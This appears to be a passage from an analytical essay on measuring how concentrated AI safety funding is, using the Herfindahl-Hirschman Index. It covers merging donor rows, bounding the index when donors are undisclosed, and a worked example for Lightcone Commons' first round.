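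The evidence for the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is weaker still. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of the AI resilience grants it was finalising in June, and some of that money is for biosecurity and young people. Dropping the row raises the HHI from 0.33 to 0.42. The foundation is an original donor, so look-through doesn't apply to it, but including it changes the HHI by more than SFF, Lightcone Commons and Astralis combined.

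Measured concentration can also change within a few months. In its summer edition, Manifund expected $350 million from Longview, $30 million from SFF and $20 million from Lightcone Commons, and did not list Astralis or GTR. The HHI of that edition is 0.37.

Counting only the smaller funders' AI safety funding makes little difference to measured concentration. In 2025, about $29 million of SFF's $34.33 million went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Applying the same proportion to SFF's 2026 row changes the HHI by 0.003.

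### Several rows for one person

Sometimes one donor has two rows under different names. If the rows have shares *a* and *b*, merging them changes the HHI by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

This is always positive, so failing to merge rows can only make a field look less concentrated than it is. It is also the formula's first term when an intermediary has a single backer. Replacing "Lightspeed Grants" with "Jaan Tallinn" is the same operation as merging that row with his other one.

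Tallinn's giving in the second half of 2023 is the clearest case. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected the round's funders to distribute $21.29 million: $9.62 million (45%) from Lightspeed Grants, about $10.12 million (48%) from Tallinn through SFF and its related company, and $1.55 million (7%) from the Future of Life Institute. Counting these as three separate donors gives an HHI of 0.44. Attributing Lightspeed's share to Tallinn adds 2 × 0.452 × 0.475 = 0.43, which almost doubles the HHI to 0.87.

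The effect is smaller on a longer list. McAleese counted Lightspeed within SFF's $30 million for 2023, alongside $46 million for Open Philanthropy and $4.3 million for the LTFF. The HHI of those three rows is 0.47. If he had given Lightspeed its own row, and all its grants were for AI safety, the HHI would have been 0.41. This 0.06 difference is twice the change in the 2024 HHI from attributing 40% of the LTFF's money to Open Philanthropy.

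Merging two rows with shares *a* and *b* adds 2*ab* to measured concentration, so it is best to start with the largest donor. If the tentative proportions hold, Tallinn's money in SFF and Lightcone Commons is about 1.9% and 1.0% of the 2026 total, and merging the two adds only 0.0004. Merging Moskovitz's part of SFF with Coefficient's row adds 0.017, over 40 times as much, although he put less into SFF than Tallinn did. Beckers has a row through GTR, and Astralis quotes him on its homepage. If he is also one of Astralis's 14 equal donors, merging his shares adds less than 0.0001, so a compiler can leave that question open.

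All the figures above treat Moskovitz and Tuna as one donor. Counting them as two people who each gave half of Coefficient's $1 billion would lower the 2026 HHI from 0.33 to 0.18 without changing who decides or pays. Using one row per household is better, since the couple give their money away together, and the same should apply to Eric and Wendy Schmidt.

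## Reporting a range when donors are undisclosed

Manifund expects Longview to move about $200 million in 2026, and outsiders don't know whose money it is. Any single HHI for the field therefore depends on a guess about Longview's clients and smaller guesses about the donors behind Coefficient, Astralis and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. It is better to report the lowest and highest HHI that the known facts allow.

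### Where the trail ends

The tentative list for Lightcone Commons' first round gives an amount for each of two donors who asked for anonymity, so only their names are missing. Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that he knew little about the giving of the round's anonymous and smaller donors, so even he may not know whether they also gave to the LTFF. More anonymous donors seem likely, because thezvi, one of the round's evaluators, thinks in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people who get rich when AI companies go public will worry about losing normal friendships and conversations if they look for places to give.

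The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. If a project's records show only a payment from that foundation, the money could have come from any of its account holders. If twenty unrelated people each give 1% of the field's money through accounts at the same charity, they add 0.002 to the HHI in total, but a compiler who enters the charity as one donor adds 0.04. The opposite error occurs when one person has accounts at two charities and the compiler records two donors.

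Readers can trace SFF's own history only because SFF explains it. Its first money, in 2019, was a grant of about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which Tallinn had funded.

Advisers may publish a total without naming the clients or the grants, as Longview does for its larger donors. Because the amount is known, the missing names affect the HHI but not the total.

Grants missing from public lists cause a different problem. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the LTFF paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, had asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports, so adding up the listed grants would understate the total by about 12%. Because the managers published the overall figure, a compiler can add a line for "unlisted grants" and divide it among the LTFF's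 donors like any other grant. The $12.16 million also supports the rough figure of $10 million for 2022, since subtracting a third of McAleese's $6.7 million for 2023, to account for January to April, leaves $9.9 million. Coefficient's unpublished grants are harder to handle because outsiders don't know their total.

### What US tax returns show

US charities file annual returns that anyone can read. These returns say much more about where money went than about where it came from.

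| Link in the chain | Who paid in | Who received the money |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Large donors named | Each grant, with the recipient's name |
| Public charity, such as a pooled fund or fiscal sponsor | Names withheld from the public copy | Organisations that received more than $5,000; individuals only as totals |
| Donor-advised fund | Names withheld | Grants appear under the charity that runs the account, with no link to the account |
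| Company or personal bank account | No public charity return | No public charity return |

A compiler can sometimes identify a missing donor from the donor's own tax return. If a private foundation gives $1 million to a pooled fund, the fund's public return doesn't show the foundation's name, but the foundation's return lists the gift. This doesn't work when the donor pays from a donor-advised fund or a bank account, and Lightcone Commons accepts both.

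Returns also arrive late, often a year or more after the money moved. Astralis and Macroscopic are based in Britain and Switzerland, so US returns will show at most what American charities gave them.

### The lowest and highest possible HHI

Let the named donors have shares *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, with *s*₁ the largest, and let *u* be the share from unknown donors. The shares, including *u*, add up to 1.

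The HHI is lowest if the unknown money came from a great many tiny donors, who add almost nothing to the sum of squares:

Lowest HHI = Σ*s_i*²

It is highest if all the unknown money came from the largest named donor, whose share becomes *s*₁ + *u*:

Highest HHI = Σ*s_i*² + 2*s*₁*u* + *u*²

Assigning all the unknown money to the largest donor gives the highest possible figure. If one donor has a share *a* and another has a smaller share *b*, moving an amount *d* from the smaller to the larger raises the sum of squared shares by 2*d*(*a* − *b*) + 2*d*², which is always positive. Such moves can continue until the largest donor has all the unknown money.

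The gap between the two figures is *u*(2*s*₁ + *u*). If one donor supplies half of a field's money, each percentage point of undisclosed money adds about 0.01 to the gap. The same undisclosed share produces a smaller gap in a field with no dominant donor.

The largest donor's share ranges from *s*₁ to *s*₁ + *u*, provided that no hidden donor is larger. Many readers will find this share easier to understand than the HHI, so both are worth reporting.

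The "tiny" donors could each give tens of thousands of dollars without raising the lowest HHI much. Habryka wants funders on Lightcone Commons to have a good chance of giving at least $50,000 in a round. If the $9 million of unclear origin in the first round had come from 180 people giving $50,000 each, the lowest HHI would rise by less than 0.001. In general, if we know there are *N* undisclosed donors, the lowest HHI rises by *u*²/*N*, which matters only when *N* is small.

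### The first round of Lightcone Commons

Habryka's July 2026 list is short enough to work through by hand. Its amounts are approximate, and those for the anonymous donors are minimums.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10 million | 41.2% |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $5 million | 20.6% |
| Anonymous donor | $3 million | 12.3% |
| A different anonymous donor | $2 million | 8.2% |
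| Long-Term Future Fund | $2 million | 8.2% |
| ARM Fund | $2 million | 8.2% |
| Timothy Telleen-Lawton | $0.2 million | 0.8% |
| Andreas Stuhlmüller | $0.1 million | 0.4% |
| Total | $24.3 million | 100% |

Treating each row as a separate donor gives an HHI of 0.25. But the anonymous donors and the two funds account for $9 million, or 37% of the money. If all of it came from tiny donors, the HHI is 0.21. If all of it came from Tallinn, the HHI is 0.65. (Tallinn's $10 million depended on other funders' money, so it would be strange if he were also one of the others. The highest figure is only a limit.)

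Some modest assumptions narrow the range a lot:

| Assumption about the $9 million | Lowest HHI | Highest HHI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| The two anonymous donors are two people | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Neither of them is a named donor | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| The LTFF's money also follows its recorded gifts | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The assumption of two donors comes from the list, which calls the second "a different anonymous donor". They can't both be Tallinn, so the highest HHI now comes from assuming that Tallinn gave the $3 million and Moskovitz the $2 million.

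We can also reasonably assume that neither anonymous donor is on the list by name, since people who give openly have little reason to hide a second gift to the same round. The highest HHI is then 0.40, which occurs if Tallinn supplied both funds' money. The range stays the same even if the anonymous donors also gave to the LTFF or the ARM Fund, because crediting Tallinn with the funds' money gives a higher HHI than crediting the anonymous donors with it.

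The last row of the table is an estimate rather than a strict limit. Tallinn's recorded gifts come to about 7% of the LTFF's lifetime income. Moskovitz and Tuna's share of the $2 million is between zero and about 24%, and I've assumed small donors gave the rest. Almost all the remaining uncertainty is then about the ARM Fund, which had announced no grants on its website by mid-2026. Caleb Parikh heads both funds, so he could probably clear up most of it by disclosing what share of each fund's money came from its largest donor.

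For the finished round, a compiler should rebuild the table from the final amounts, using the same two formulas. Lightcone Commons has since decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. By the start of November, the round's expected size had grown to $45 million. If the four named people kept to their July amounts and nothing were known about the other $29.7 million, the HHI could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.79.

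Lightcone Commons leaves much of the disclosure to its users. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, funders can choose to publish the grants they made, and evaluators can publish their priorities, including how much of each recommendation the round filled. An evaluator's list would identify projects and amounts but not necessarily donors, so it would help estimate the total more than the HHI. If two evaluators recommended the same project, adding their lists could count its grant twice.

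More pooled funds may join later rounds. The Epistemics Fund, sponsored by the organisation Ought, takes applications through the platform, and Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* explains that these applications also enter the standard round. If the fund pays for grants there, its donors will need tracing too.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) 2026 table is a good model for the platform. It lists separate amounts for Tallinn and Moskovitz where both paid, so there is no need to estimate a range. For example, the Agent Foundations Field Network was due $37,000 from Tallinn and $166,000 from Moskovitz. The proportional rule would have credited Moskovitz with only $93,000 of this grant, because he supplied 46% of the main round's money.

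### Longview's clients and the field in 2026

Longview's website listed the total it had directed to AI risk since 2018 as $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026, a difference of $177 million in about six months. Longview reported directing over $50 million in 2025, including its work on nuclear weapons, and a member of its staff later gave a figure of over $60 million. So it seems to have moved about three times as much in half a year as in all of 2025.

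The increase is probably real, but it was calculated from two readings of a website, not from a list of grants. It may include pledges, or money from 2025 that Longview added late. It is also a poor guide to the rate for the rest of the year. Manifund's summer estimate of $350 million for 2026 came from doubling the first half. Its November estimate of $200 million leaves only $23 million for the second half, which would make sense if one or two very large grants made up most of the increase.

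Longview has said little about who its clients are. Small donors to its public fund supplied at most 3% of the money Longview moved in 2025. For individual advice, it looks for donors who can give at least $1 million a year. It helped to organise a summit for signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, but those who attended were not necessarily clients.

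Proceeds from the Anthropic listing can't explain the rise, because the company went public after June. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some employees may have sold shares privately before the listing.

For the HHI, it matters much less how many clients Longview has than whether Moskovitz and Tuna are among them. The next table attributes all of Coefficient's money to the couple and divides SFF's and Lightcone Commons' money as before. It treats the donors to Astralis, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the smaller intermediaries as tiny. Only the assumption about Longview changes:

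| Source of Longview's money | HHI if Longview moves $200 million | HHI if it moves $350 million |
|---|---|---|
| Many clients who give nowhere else | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| One client who gives nowhere else | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Half from Moskovitz and Tuna, half from many others | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| All from Moskovitz and Tuna | 0.47 | 0.50 |

A single unknown person giving $200 million would be one of the largest donors in the field, yet the HHI would be only 0.01 higher than if the money came from hundreds of people. The last row is unlikely, since the couple already have Coefficient to advise them. A smaller share is quite possible, because Moskovitz doesn't use Coefficient for everything and has also given through SFF and Lightcone Commons.

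The range for the whole field also has to allow for the other unknown donors. If, as before, we assume that up to 20% of Coefficient's $1 billion came from outside donors, the undisclosed money comes to $580 million, or 31% of the total, and the HHI is between 0.23 and 0.61.

Astralis narrows this range without naming any donors, by stating that it has well over a dozen and that none is dominant. If "none dominant" means that nobody supplied more than a quarter, Moskovitz and Tuna can account for at most $25 million of Astralis's $100 million, and the highest HHI falls to 0.55.

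Longview could narrow the range more with a similar statement. If it said that its money came from many clients and that none of them also gave through Coefficient, the highest possible HHI would fall from 0.55 to 0.40. Coefficient could narrow the range about as much by publishing the share of its AI fund that comes from outside donors. If that share were 20%, the highest possible HHI would be 0.40, and if it were zero, the lowest would rise from 0.23 to 0.34.

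### A template for reporting

A concentration figure for AI safety funding should come with the net total, the attribution rule, the share of money traced to original donors, the range, and the disclosures that would narrow the range most. The template below is filled in for the July list and for the field in 2026.

| Item | Lightcone Commons, July 2026 list | AI safety field, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
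| Net total | $24.3 million in tentative pledges, before fees | About $1.85 billion expected, with some possible double counting |
| Attribution rule | Named people credited with their own pledges; anonymous donors treated as two other people; the two funds' money left unassigned | Moskovitz and Tuna credited with 80% to 100% of Coefficient's money; SFF and Lightcone Commons divided by donor; other intermediaries' money left unassigned |
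| Share traced to named donors | 63% | 69%, counting a fifth of Coefficient's money as untraced |
| Range for the HHI | 0.23 to 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Range for the largest donor's share | 41% to 58% | 45% to 73% |
| Most useful disclosures | Largest donor's share of the LTFF and the ARM Fund | Whether Longview's clients also give through Coefficient; the outside share of Coefficient's AI fund |

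The field's range covers only uncertainty about who the donors were. Errors in the amounts are additional and can be just as large. If Coefficient gave $527 million to AI safety instead of $1 billion, every figure in the column would change. A compiler who doubts an amount should calculate the range with each possible figure and state which figure each range uses.

The middle of the range is not a best estimate. For the field, the middle is 0.39, but nothing makes that figure more likely than 0.34. The HHI would be 0.34 if Moskovitz and Tuna supplied all of Coefficient's money and nearly all the other unknown donors gave small amounts. Someone who needs one number should choose the assumptions that seem most likely and print them beside the result.

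A fund can help a great deal by answering three questions, none of which requires naming anyone:

1. How many donors did the fund have this year?
2. What share of the money came from the largest one?
3. Does any donor who supplied more than a tenth also give through another major AI safety funder?

The third answer is the most valuable but also the one a fund is least likely to know, because a donor needn't tell one adviser about another.

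The largest donor may also change. KSL reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. If 1% of that went to AI safety in a single year, the $1.1 billion would exceed Coefficient's row for 2026. The co-founders would probably use several intermediaries, and some might give anonymously. A compiler who kept assigning all the unknown money to Moskovitz and Tuna could then set the top of the HHI range too low.
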